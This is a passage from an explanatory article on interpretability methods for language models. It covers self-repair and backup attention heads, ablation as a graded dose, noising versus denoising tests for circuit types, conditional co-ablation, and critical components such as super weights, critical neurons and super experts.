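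Attention heads can also oppose earlier components, which partly explains what happens in the Mary and John circuit. In 2023, McDougall and colleagues described copy suppression in head 10.7 of GPT-2 small (head 7 in layer 10), one of the two negative name movers. When the name movers in layer 9 write "Mary" into the residual stream, head 10.7 attends to "Mary" in the sentence and lowers the name's score. Without the name movers, the head attends less to "Mary" and subtracts less, which offsets some of the loss. Wang and colleagues speculate that such heads help the model hedge, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

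The backup heads don't fit the idea of an emergency reserve very well either, because Rushing and Nanda found that they also copy names on ordinary text, with nothing removed. The backup heads also began copying in the Mary and John task when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. One explanation is that many heads can do the job, and the earliest one to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. Removing that head also removes the signal, so a later head does the job instead. Rushing and Nanda found some support for this explanation but also evidence against it. For instance, induction heads and previous token heads did not seem to have replacements.

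### Ablation as a dose (2026)

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that opposition of this kind explains self-repair in general. Earlier experiments couldn't settle this because they only compared the model with a component present and with it removed. In that comparison, a component that switches on when another is removed can look the same as one that responds in proportion to the lost signal. Ahmad and colleagues therefore weakened the signal in steps.

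In the experiments, four open models with seven to nine billion weights, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted, such as the city where a tower stands. The measure was a logit difference, which is the average score of the words for the right verdict minus the average score of the words for the wrong one.

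In each model, the verdict depended heavily on a core of one or two MLP neurons. Giving the core the value it had on the partner statement reduced the logit difference by 53% to 57%. The core still isn't a bottleneck, because the models favoured the right verdict on average even after this swap, which both removes the correct signal and inserts a wrong one. If the reduction grows steadily with the size of the change, neutralising the core would reduce the logit difference by about half as much.

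**The dose axis.** Let a be the core's normal value on a statement and m the midpoint between that value and its value on the partner. A dose λ sets the core to

m + λ(a − m)

At λ = 1 the core has its normal value. At λ = 0 it carries no information about whether the statement is true, and at λ = −1 it has the partner's value.

Any standard ablation also sets the core to some value, so it corresponds to a dose. Suppose a core neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 3. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives λ = −1.5, since 3 − 1.5 × 2 = 0. An ablation intended to delete the signal would therefore insert a stronger "false" signal than the false statement itself produces.

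Mean ablation gives a λ near 0 on average if the reference set contains equal numbers of true and false statements, but λ for individual pairs can be far from 0. If another pair has the values 4.2 and 3.8, setting the neuron to an average of 3 gives λ = −5. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as extreme as 5.1 in their data. Resample ablation gives a dose near 1 or −1, depending on whether the other statement is true or false. This variation may explain some of the noise in earlier measurements of self-repair.

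**The law.** At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much 81 later components contributed to the verdict. To do this, they swapped a component's output for its value on the partner statement, with the partner's core weakened to match, and recorded how much the logit difference fell. A positive contribution E means that the component supports the right verdict, and a negative one means that it opposes it. Between λ = 1 and λ = −1, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

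E = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core is neutral, using information from elsewhere, and γ (gamma) is how strongly it responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a component a relay if γ is positive, meaning it passes the core's signal on, and a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens.

The strongest counterweight in the Qwen model is a neuron in its last layer, with own = −1.79 and γ = −1.16. The law predicts that it contributes −2.95 in the intact model, −1.79 with a neutral core and −0.63 with the core fully reversed. The measured values were about −2.87 in the intact model and −0.51 with the core fully reversed. The neuron opposes the right verdict across this range, but less strongly as the core moves toward full reversal. Its net effect supported the right verdict only when Ahmad and colleagues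 pushed the core beyond λ = −1, to values that the real statements don't produce.

Of the 81 components, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The same components also responded in versions of the models without instruction training, so that training didn't create the effect. Rushing and Nanda had found rescaling to be important, but it explained at most 4.5% of the response in the neurons that Ahmad and colleagues checked. They attribute the difference to their method of swapping a value, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream as deleting it does.

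### How far does the law hold?

The straight line is an approximation. Ahmad and colleagues fitted it at λ = 1, 0 and −1 and tested it at ½ and −½. Its predictions were typically off by 9% of a component's range, and a curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the squared error. Beyond λ = −1, the responses level off and the line fails for most components.

Another limitation is that Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "fake" and "wrong", so the proportion of counterweights among them is weak evidence about the rest of the model. They also tested just one task, with a one-word answer. In the three models for which they report repair, the main counterweights restored only 6% to 11% of what the intervention destroyed, compared with 70% in the Hydra experiments.

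The law did hold in a circuit that other researchers had mapped. Ahmad and colleagues used two of the three name movers in GPT-2 small as the core and measured the ten heads in later layers that belong to the Mary and John circuit. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, more than twice the other nine slopes combined. The steepest backup had a slope of −0.13. By this measure, most of the compensation comes from one head that lowers Mary's score less than before, rather than from backups that raise it.

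This is hard to reconcile with Gong and colleagues' finding that the backups' direct contribution rose by 1.11, but the experiments differ. Gong and colleagues removed all three name movers and measured only what the backups wrote directly to the output. Ahmad and colleagues altered two name movers, left out the backups in layer 9 because the change couldn't reach them, and measured effects after later heads had responded.

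### Spares or counterweights?

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that compensation is a standing opposition that ablation releases. Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the name movers are gone. The two descriptions overlap more than they seem to, because a negative γ only means that a component's contribution rises as the core weakens. It doesn't mean that the component opposes the right answer. Three imaginary components with the same slope show the difference:

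| Later component | own | γ | Contribution in the intact model | Contribution with a neutral core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Gradual spare | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Helper | 3 | −2 | 1 | 3 |

The opponent, the gradual spare and the helper all make up for 2 when the core loses its signal, and all count as counterweights. The gradual spare and the helper supply the answer themselves, while the opponent only stops doing harm.

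Real components of each type seem to exist. In the Qwen model, eight of the nine counterweights have a negative own value, so they still oppose the right verdict when the core is neutral. A neuron in layer 24 of the Mistral model is a gradual spare, with own = 0.095 and γ = −0.093, so it contributes almost nothing in the intact model and 0.095 when the core is neutral. The backups in GPT-2 small resemble the helper as a group, since they already contributed 0.57 before any name movers were removed, and contributed more as Gong and colleagues removed more name movers. It is therefore too strong to call these heads "dormant" and misleading to describe them as "opposition".

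Removing the later component along with the core distinguishes opponents from the other kinds of component. Once the core is neutral, removing the opponent in the table causes no further loss, while removing the gradual spare causes a further loss of 2. Removing the backups along with the name movers does more damage than removing the name movers alone, which is good evidence that the backups supply part of the answer.

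Unlike all three, a true switch would stay at its resting value while the core weakened a little, then rise once the signal fell below some threshold. Ahmad and colleagues say such a component would contradict their account, but that their results don't rule one out. Five of the seven backups they could test in GPT-2 small had a measurable slope, which is evidence that those five aren't switches. The other two showed no clear response under their main method.

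Their experiments could also miss a switch. They averaged over hundreds of statements, so if a component switched on at a different dose for each statement, the average would still rise gradually. Their smallest change to the core moved it a quarter of the way to its value on the partner statement. A better test would use much smaller steps and plot each statement separately. It would also have to include components chosen because they become important after a removal, whatever words their weights promote.

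How an editor could prepare depends on whether the backup responds gradually or switches on only when the core is removed. An editor can detect a gradual backup without removing the core, because it responds as soon as the core is slightly weakened. Gong and colleagues prove that the usual measurements of a single component in an intact model can be identical for a perfectly dormant backup and a component that does nothing, so an editor could find a dormant backup only after removing what it backs up.

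## How can one test which kind of circuit a behaviour uses?

Removing either half of an either-or pair changes nothing, and neither does removing a component that has no role at all. To tell circuits apart, a researcher therefore needs more than single removals. The procedure below has four measurements and a set of controls. The five toy circuits, each with a logit difference of 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, would give these results:

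| Circuit | Fall from noising one component | Rise from denoising one component | Removals for 80% damage | Interaction between two components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 4 | 4 | 1 | – |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Either-or pair | 0 | 4 | 2 | +4 |
| Both-or-nothing pair | 4 | 0 | 1 | −4 |
| Relay | 4 | 4 | 1 | −4 |

### Step 1: Remove each component alone

The researcher replaces each component's output in turn and records how far the logit difference falls. A large fall means the behaviour depends on that component on the tested prompts, at least if the controls in step 5 support this conclusion.

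If ablating a component causes no fall, the result is harder to interpret. The component may be irrelevant, but it may also have a substitute, or its helpful and harmful effects may cancel out. With resample ablation, it may also do the same job on both prompts, so the swap changes nothing. The later steps should therefore still include components that have no effect when ablated alone.

For example, in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a model with 51 million weights on short stories and on a memory task that required it to repeat a code word from earlier in the text. Xu chose four heads in the first layer because their outputs began to vary with the prompt just as the model learned the task. The trained model recalled the code word 84% of the time. Removing the four heads one at a time left accuracy at 83%, 81%, 77% and 60%, but removing all four left it at 15%. Someone looking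 only for large single effects would have found just one of the four heads.

### Step 2: Compare noising with denoising

The researcher now noises each component in the clean run and denoises it in the corrupted run. The component in the solo circuit scores 4 both times, because the behaviour depends on it alone. Each half of the either-or pair scores 0 when noised and 4 when denoised, because one clean half is enough. Each half of the both-or-nothing pair scores 4 when noised and 0 when denoised, because both halves must be clean. Each component of the sum scores 1 both times, which is its share of the total. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a search using only noising will therefore miss the inputs of an OR gate, and one using only denoising will miss the inputs of an AND gate.

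Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, turn this comparison into an exact quantity. Write Y for the logit difference. The two scores are

N = Y(clean run) − Y(clean run with the component corrupted)

D = Y(corrupted run with the component clean) − Y(corrupted run)

The gap N − D measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. It is 0 if the effects add. It is positive if the component needs the rest of the model to be clean, as in the both-or-nothing pair, and negative if the rest of the model makes it unnecessary, as in the either-or pair.

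They measured both scores for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of Mary and John prompts. Denoising head 9.9, one of the name movers, raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than denoising any other head. Noising it lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranked twelfth, so it behaves like an input to an OR gate. The nine heads that help detect the repeated name behave like inputs to AND gates. Noising placed all nine among the 26 most important heads, but denoising placed only one there, at 19th. Restoring a signal that "John" has occurred twice has little effect while the later heads are still processing a prompt with three other names.

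In a chain of components that relay a signal, restoring any stage restores the output, so every stage scores 4 on both tests, just as the solo component does. Only the number of components with that score distinguishes the relay from the solo component. Restoring the last stage works even though the earlier stages remain corrupted, because its saved activation was computed from clean earlier stages. A high denoising score therefore doesn't prove that a component performed the computation by itself.

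Early stages of real chains often score lower on denoising than they would in the relay, because later stages also need other inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt replaces both words, restoring the neuron's clean activation brings back "Prize", but restoring the head's does not, because "Peace" is still missing. Corrupting one word at a time would show which component depends on which word.

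The comparison fails in two situations. One is when the clean and corrupted prompts are too similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the gap between N and D shrinks as the swap changes the component, or the rest of the model, less. For a grammar task whose prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996, where 1 means the same order. The correlation was 0.919 for Mary and John prompts with the names swapped, and 0.509 when the corrupted prompt had three new names. Equal scores are therefore good evidence of an additive circuit only if the prompts differ substantially.

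The other situation is a dormant backup. It is inactive in the clean run, so its activation from that run contains nothing useful, and copying that activation elsewhere has no effect. Head 10.2 of GPT-2 small, a documented backup, comes close to this. It scored 0.05 when noised and about 0.12 when denoised, but noising it after removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.31.

### Step 3: Remove more and more components

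The next step is to rank the components, remove the top one, then the top two, and so on, and plot the damage each time. Damage here is the share of the behaviour that has gone:

damage = (intact logit difference − logit difference after removal) ÷ (intact logit difference − corrupted logit difference)

The number of removals needed for 80% damage is a convenient summary, since real circuits rarely reach exactly 100%. The sum needs four removals, because three give only 75%. A circuit of forty equal additive components would need 32. The shape of the curve also helps distinguish circuits, since the sum's damage rises in equal steps, while the either-or pair's stays at zero after the first removal and jumps to 100% after the second.

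*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) gives a practical version of this test for whole models. It removes 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 20, 32 and so on heads in ranked order, then repeats this for five random orderings. A ranking is informative only if its curve rises faster than the random ones. All the curves must meet once no heads are left, which provides a check for programming errors.

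Whether a circuit counts as concentrated or distributed can depend on the threshold chosen. Xu tested induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. In OLMo 1B, removing two heads did essentially all the damage that removing induction heads could do. In Pythia 1B, the full damage required removing between 6 and 11 heads, which looks more distributed, but removing the first three did 94% of it. By the 80% rule, both circuits are concentrated. The comparison is also fragile because the models predicted the right token in only 1% and 4% of cases before any heads were removed.

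The count also depends on how the heads are ranked. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ranked heads by how strongly their attention followed the induction pattern, then removed the top five in each of several models. This destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the ability, depending on the model. The heads that look most like induction heads aren't necessarily the ones that matter most, so a slow decline in the ability as heads are removed may only mean that the ranking was poor.

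#### The blind spot of greedy search

Ranking components by the damage from step 1 fails when components can replace each other. Suppose that in a model with 144 heads, one head contributes 1 to the logit difference, a pair of heads contributes 3 as long as either one remains, and the other 141 heads do nothing. Removing the right three heads destroys the behaviour. But a ranking by single effects puts the lone head first and leaves the other 143 tied at zero. If the ties are ordered randomly, it takes 97 removals on average to remove both heads in the pair, which makes the three-head circuit look widely distributed.

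A greedy search, which measures every remaining head again after each removal, does better but still needs about 50 removals. It picks arbitrarily among the tied heads until it happens to remove one half of the pair, and the other half stands out only after that. Ranking heads by the larger of their two scores from step 2 would avoid the problem here, because each half of the pair scores 3 when denoised.

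Programs that search for circuits by pruning have the same weakness. The one by Conmy and colleagues works backwards from the output. It temporarily replaces each connection's value with a corrupted one, and permanently drops the connection if the model's predictions change by less than a threshold. With an OR gate, corrupting the first input makes no difference, so the program drops it. The second input now has no substitute, so the program keeps it. If the program visited the inputs in the opposite order, it would keep the other one. Chen and colleagues note that faster programs, which estimate each connection's effect from a gradient, can miss both inputs, because a small change to either has no effect.

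Chen and colleagues address this problem by testing every connection with both noising and denoising in the same search. On three tasks in GPT-2 small, removing the resulting circuits did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone. The circuits also varied less between runs of the search. Even so, any cumulative curve gives only an upper limit on the number of removals required, since a smaller, untested set might do the same damage.

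The curve can even go down. In the experiments by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, removing the 26 heads of the Mary and John circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help while the circuit is present, and removing only them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is removed, they push the model towards the wrong name, so removing them too raises the logit difference by 1.08. Plotting the whole curve is therefore better than reporting one point.

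### Step 4: Measure interactions

Interactions show why a curve has its shape. For two components A and B,

interaction = damage from removing both − damage from removing A − damage from removing B

with damage now meaning the fall in the logit difference. If the components work independently, as in the sum, the interaction is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. Redundant components have a positive interaction, which for the either-or pair is 4 − 0 − 0 = 4. Components that need each other have a negative one, because the separate removals count the same loss twice, so the both-or-nothing pair gives 4 − 4 − 4 = −4.

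The Mary and John circuit contains both negative and positive interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 36 pairs in which one head helps detect the repeated name and the other uses that signal to turn attention away from John. All 36 interactions were negative, as one would expect of successive stages. The interaction between the name movers as a group and head 10.2 was +0.26.

The measure of damage needs care, because accuracy can make even an additive circuit look redundant. In Xu's memory task, removing the four heads separately lowered accuracy by a total of 37 percentage points, while removing them together lowered it by 69. Part of this apparent interaction of +32 may come from using accuracy.

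There is also a limit to how much damage removing heads can do, and reaching it can create a negative interaction. In four of the models in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, the five top induction heads and the rest of a larger cluster of heads did much more damage in total when removed separately than when removed together. This result fits parts that need each other, or a cluster so important that losing most of it leaves little else to damage. The paper describes the parts as overlapping, which might suggest that one can replace the other, but then removing either would do little damage.

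Opposite interactions can also cancel out in a single score. If two heads are redundant on half of the prompts (+4) and need each other on the other half (−4), their average interaction is 0, the same as for independent heads. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) therefore scores each pair separately for redundancy and for synergy, which is how much the two heads achieve only in combination. Across 45 pairs of heads in the Mary and John circuit, redundancy was greatest between duplicate token heads and induction heads, which detect the repeated name by different routes. Synergy was greatest between induction heads and the heads that act on their signal. Head 9.9 and two other heads had almost no effect when removed alone but a clear effect when removed in pairs.

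Testing components in pairs can miss redundancy among three or more. Suppose that three components can each produce the whole behaviour. Removing any one or two of them has no effect, so every pair has an interaction of 0, but removing all three lowers the score by 4. Testing every larger group soon becomes impossible, so a researcher needs a way to choose which groups to test.

### Conditional co-ablation

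In July 2026, Gong and colleagues proposed a method called conditional co-ablation for finding backups. It starts from a primary set, a group of components that the researcher already believes to be important, and works as follows:

1. Remove a candidate from the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Remove the primary set, then remove the candidate as well, and measure how much the second removal changes the output.
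3. Subtract the first change from the second. The difference is the candidate's score.

A high score means the candidate became more important when the primary set was removed. If one half of the either-or pair is the primary set, the other half changes the logit difference by 0 in the first measurement and 4 in the second, so it scores 4. Each component of the sum scores 0, because it matters equally with or without the others. In the both-or-nothing pair, the second half scores −4, because it has no effect once the first half is gone.

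Gong and colleagues measure changes in the scores of all tokens instead of the logit difference. They give more weight to tokens to which the intact model assigns higher probability, so the method works without anyone specifying the right answer. It needs only two measurements per candidate, however large the primary set is. They prove that the change in a candidate's effect combines its interactions with every subset of the primary set. In the example with three interchangeable components, using two of them as the primary set would reveal the third.

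Measurements on the intact model can't replace testing a backup after the primary component has been removed. Suppose a receiver adds up its inputs but never outputs more than 4. The primary component and a backup each send it 4, so its inputs total 8 and it outputs 4. Removing the backup or changing it slightly leaves the output at 4. A component that has the value 4 but connects to nothing has the same activation as the backup, the same zero effect when removed and the same zero gradient, so any score computed from those three numbers is the same for both. Removing the backup reduces the output to 0 only after the primary component has been removed.

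In the main test, the primary set was the three name movers of GPT-2 small, and the task was to find the eight documented backups among the other 141 heads. Gong and colleagues scored each ranking by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head (0.5 for guessing). Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, while the best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665. Measuring the candidates only after removing the name movers, without subtracting each candidate's importance in the intact model, gave at most 0.767. The subtraction matters because some heads are already important before the name movers are removed.

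AUC can be high even when the eight backups don't all rank at the top. Average precision is stricter, since it equals 1 only if they fill the top eight places, and it was 0.557. The best method on the intact model scored 0.098.

Removing any important heads might have made the backups stand out. To check, Gong and colleagues tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 most like the name movers in the damage they did, in how far they changed the output, and in depth. With these as the primary set, the AUC was only 0.40, slightly worse than guessing, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

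The result also shows the method's main limitation, that the researcher has to supply the right primary set. Steps 1 to 3 can suggest one, and denoising is especially useful because backups don't hide a component's ability to restore the behaviour. But a researcher who starts with the wrong heads will still get a ranking, and won't be able to tell from it that they were wrong.

It is also uncertain what counts as a backup. Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads by their direct effect on the output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead measured each head's total effect, and found that removing the name movers barely changed it for three of the four heads that most resemble name movers. The 0.941 therefore measures agreement with one definition of a backup.

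Evidence from other circuits is positive but weaker. Gong and colleagues measured how much repair individual heads provide by holding each at its normal output after a removal. The conditional scores agreed with this measure in eleven of twelve tests on four kinds of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight models outside the GPT-2 family, adding the selected heads to an incomplete induction circuit improved it more than adding random heads did. In five of the eight, the selected heads also improved it more than each model's next-strongest induction heads, which was a harder comparison.

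### Step 5: Run the controls

Removing enough of any model will break it, so the damage from a removal means little without a comparison. The simplest comparison is to remove the same number of randomly chosen components from the same layers. The small model still recalled the code word 85% of the time after Xu removed four other heads from its first layer. Such a control isn't always available. In Pythia-2.8B, the cluster that *The Communication Map of a Transformer* identified contains 443 of the 1,024 heads. Removing it destroyed 97.1% of the induction ability, while removing as many heads from the rest of the model destroyed 2.9%. But those other heads came from different layers, and a control from the same layers had to include 222 of the cluster's own heads because there were too few others.

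One can also compare how removals affect unrelated tasks. Removing all 16 first-layer heads from Xu's model cut recall to 13%, close to the 15% after removing four. But on ordinary stories, the model's prediction error rose from 1.71 to 3.96 without the 16 heads and only to 1.82 without the four. A component can also appear in many circuits for reasons that have little to do with any of them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) identifies three heads that belong to the circuits for all six tasks it tested in Llama-3.2-3B. One of them is an attention sink, a head that mostly attends to the first token whatever the text.

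#### Several replacement values

A component may look like a bottleneck only because the value used to replace its output was misleading. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which may make the model process the prompt as if it were a different one, or put the model into a state that never arose in training.

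Their method, optimal ablation, reduces spoofing by using the constant that does the least harm. For a component A, it is the value

a* = the a that minimises the average of L(model with A set to a, intact model)

where the average is over the prompts for the task and L measures how far the two sets of predictions differ. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent.

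No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average than a*, the constant that minimises average damage. Zero and mean ablation each use one constant, so neither can do better than a*. Ordinary resample ablation picks a value at random, so its expected damage is an average of the damage done by many constants, which can't be lower than the damage done by the best of them.

The difference is large in practice. For the median head or MLP block in GPT-2 small, tested on Mary and John prompts, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So most of the damage measured by those three methods was spoofing. The gap was much smaller for resampling from a matched prompt (the same sentence with different names), where optimal ablation did 88.9% as much damage.

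Comparing ablation methods helps identify the type of circuit. If a behaviour fails under zero ablation but survives optimal ablation, the component isn't a bottleneck, since the model can perform the behaviour without its information. If the behaviour fails under both, that is strong evidence of a bottleneck. Zero ablation is harsh but still useful. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) used it to test whether groups of heads were necessary for whole benchmarks, because the versions of mean ablation it tried often barely distinguished the groups.

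#### New inputs

All these measurements describe the model on particular prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking for a circuit with similar prompts, which isolate what each component responds to, and then confirming it with varied prompts.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested how much the circuit itself changes with the prompts. The models had to copy from a random sequence, predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers divided words into four bands, from rare to common, and added a fifth condition that mixed them in natural proportions. They ran Conmy and colleagues' kind of search three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, with new words each time, which produced 75 circuits. Each circuit outperformed 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and removing it reduced accuracy to zero or nearly zero.

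The circuits nevertheless looked quite different. In Pythia-1.4B, the largest model, most of this variation came from repeating the search. Two circuits from the same band had on average only 38.5% of their combined connections in common, compared with 36.6% for two circuits from different bands. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

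Makou and colleagues then took the connections found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. If the added connections were specialised, they should have helped mainly with words from their own band. In Pythia-1.4B, the added connections raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 on the others. The researchers call this phantom specialisation because the circuits differ in structure but apparently not in what they compute.

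The core of the circuit was much more stable. In the four larger models, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the full circuit and a strict core of connections that appeared in all five. Requiring all five was too strict, because the strict core alone kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B, though it kept 71% in the smallest model.

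A greedy search would produce this pattern if the model had interchangeable routes, because the search keeps one route and drops the others, and small differences between prompts decide which one it keeps. But removing one circuit reduced accuracy to zero, so the routes can't be completely separate. If they were, the remaining routes would still have done the task. The routes probably all depend on shared connections. A single search can therefore omit substitutes and include connections that the model can easily replace. Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search on new prompts and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

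A circuit that is stable on some inputs may not work as well on others. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with common words scored only 71.7% on rarer words, while those found with rarer words scored 92.1% on common ones. The copying task also has only one simple rule. When Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow either of two rules depending on a cue, the same tests did find different circuits, so the method can detect separate mechanisms when they exist.

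## Do large models have single critical components, and do these serve one behaviour only?

Many large models can't write sensible text without a few particular parts, in some cases a single weight. Editing one of these parts would affect everything the model does. A surgical edit needs a rarer kind of component, one that only one behaviour depends on. A paper from May 2026 reports that in some recent models a single attention component supports each of two quite different tasks, but its evidence doesn't show that the component is specific to them. Other researchers did test for specificity, and found that circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks mostly overlap from one task to the next.

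### Super weights

The smallest known point of failure in a large model is a single weight. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that setting one particular weight of Llama-7B to zero made the model write gibberish. They call such a weight a super weight. Average accuracy on seven standard tests fell from 70% to 35%. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, rose from 5.7 to 1,211 on Wikipedia text. Setting the 7,000 other largest weights to zero instead lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

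The super weight is in the last matrix of an early MLP block. That matrix takes the values u of the block's neurons and computes what the block adds to each coordinate j of the residual stream:

yⱼ = Σₖ Wⱼₖ uₖ

Usually many terms contribute to this sum. But in layer 2 of Llama-7B, neuron 7003 has an unusually large value at one token position, and the weight connecting it to coordinate 3968 is also unusually large. Their product is much larger than the rest of the sum and creates what Yu and colleagues call a super activation. This activation stays in the residual stream at the same size through all the later layers, whatever the prompt. Removing the weight, which they call a super weight, makes the activation 75% smaller.

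Losing the super activation accounts for only part of the damage. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the activation, the model recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. The weight also affects the same coordinate at every other token, and removing it makes the model assign more probability to common words such as "the". Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81%. Without the super weight, its top prediction is "the", at 9%.

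*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) repeated the experiment on five models with known super weights, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two weights raised perplexity 3,663-fold, from 13 to 47,951. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions, fell from 60.6% to 27.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose even more steeply, but its accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so ranking four given answers is evidently easier for a damaged model than writing text.

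They then zeroed the largest weights in five more models as candidate super weights, with practically no effect. They present this as evidence that super weights don't matter in every model. It mainly shows that size is a poor way to find super weights, since Yu and colleagues had already reported that some weights larger than the super weight hardly matter. Yu and colleagues find super weights by looking for sudden spikes in the matrix's inputs and outputs.

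But models seem to differ in how much they depend on one outlier channel. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes LLaDA-8B, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. One channel of its activations is far larger than the rest at every position, and removing that channel makes the model repeat itself. Removing the largest channel of Llama-3.1-8B lowers its accuracy only slightly.

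### Critical neurons that cover for one another

Some models collapse only when several neurons are removed together. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest such group in 21 models. They added noise to the input, ranked neurons by how much their values changed, and removed them, starting with those that changed most, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. This took between 3 and 45 neurons. In Qwen2.5-72B, removing three of more than a billion neurons reduced the model's scores to zero on all seven benchmarks, which ranged from coding to factual questions.

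Their method found four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and they tried removing every subset of the four:

| Neurons removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | 1,585,571 |

None of the four neurons is a bottleneck, because the model keeps working as long as any one of them is intact. The results look much more like the either-or pair, with four members instead of two, than like what Qin and colleagues suggest, which is that each neuron depends on input from the others. If that were right, removing one neuron would have done most of the damage that removing all four does. The 3B version of the model behaves the same way.

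This is another reason to be cautious about the failed search for super weights. Subramanian and colleagues found no effect in five models, two of which are the base versions of these two Llama models, and they zeroed only two weights in each. Even with the right candidates, zeroing two at a time could miss a group of four.

The critical neurons are also not at all specific to one behaviour. Qin and colleagues found the same neurons using text in five languages, and these neurons remained critical after fine-tuning.

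The importance of less extreme neurons depends more on the text. *Supernodes and Halos* (Cherilyn and Safaai, 2026) estimated how much removing each MLP neuron would raise Llama-3.1-8B's prediction error. In the median layer, the top 1% of neurons (144 out of 14,336) accounted for 58.7% of the total estimated increase. But when the top neurons were listed separately for encyclopedia articles, general web text, code and scientific papers, pairs of lists shared only about 11% of their neurons on average. This is some specialisation by kind of text rather than by behaviour, though sampling noise may account for part of it.

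### Super experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP block consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. One might expect such a model to be harder to break, since most experts are idle on any given token. But Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found a handful of experts in each model that do far more damage when removed than the same number of random ones:

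| Model | Experts | Super experts | Average score | Without super experts | Without random experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 3 | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 1,782 | 2 | 60.3 | 43.9 | 60.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 256 | 1 | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15,677 | 10 | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 |

(DeepSeek-R1 took harder tests than the other three, so its scores aren't comparable with theirs.)

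Removing Qwen3's three super experts lowered its score by 47 percentage points on grade-school maths problems but by only 3.5 on ARC-Easy. When the model had to reason in writing before answering, removing them reduced its score on competition mathematics from 80% to zero.

The length of the answers is a simpler explanation for this than super experts specialising in mathematics. A multiple-choice question takes one decision, while a long solution gives the model many chances to go wrong. On one set of maths problems, the damaged models repeated themselves in nearly every answer until they reached the output limit. The damaged DeepSeek-R1 also scored zero on coding, although its perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 3.3 to 5.2.

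Super experts affect so many behaviours because they give the first token of a text an extremely large activation, which makes attention heads in later layers direct much of their attention there. When Su and colleagues removed the super experts from Qwen3, attention to the first token fell by around 90% in most layers. The removal therefore disturbs attention heads throughout the model, including those in circuits for unrelated tasks.

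### Training only the critical weights

If one weight matters so much, adjusting it might seem an efficient way to change a model. Subramanian and colleagues tried this by training OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy questions while freezing all but a chosen set of weights:

| What training could change | Weights trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0 | 60.7% |
| "Super weights" | 100 | 25.3% |
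| "Super weights" | 4,096 | 26.3% |
| "Super weights" and their neighbours in the matrix | 36,864 | 25.6% |
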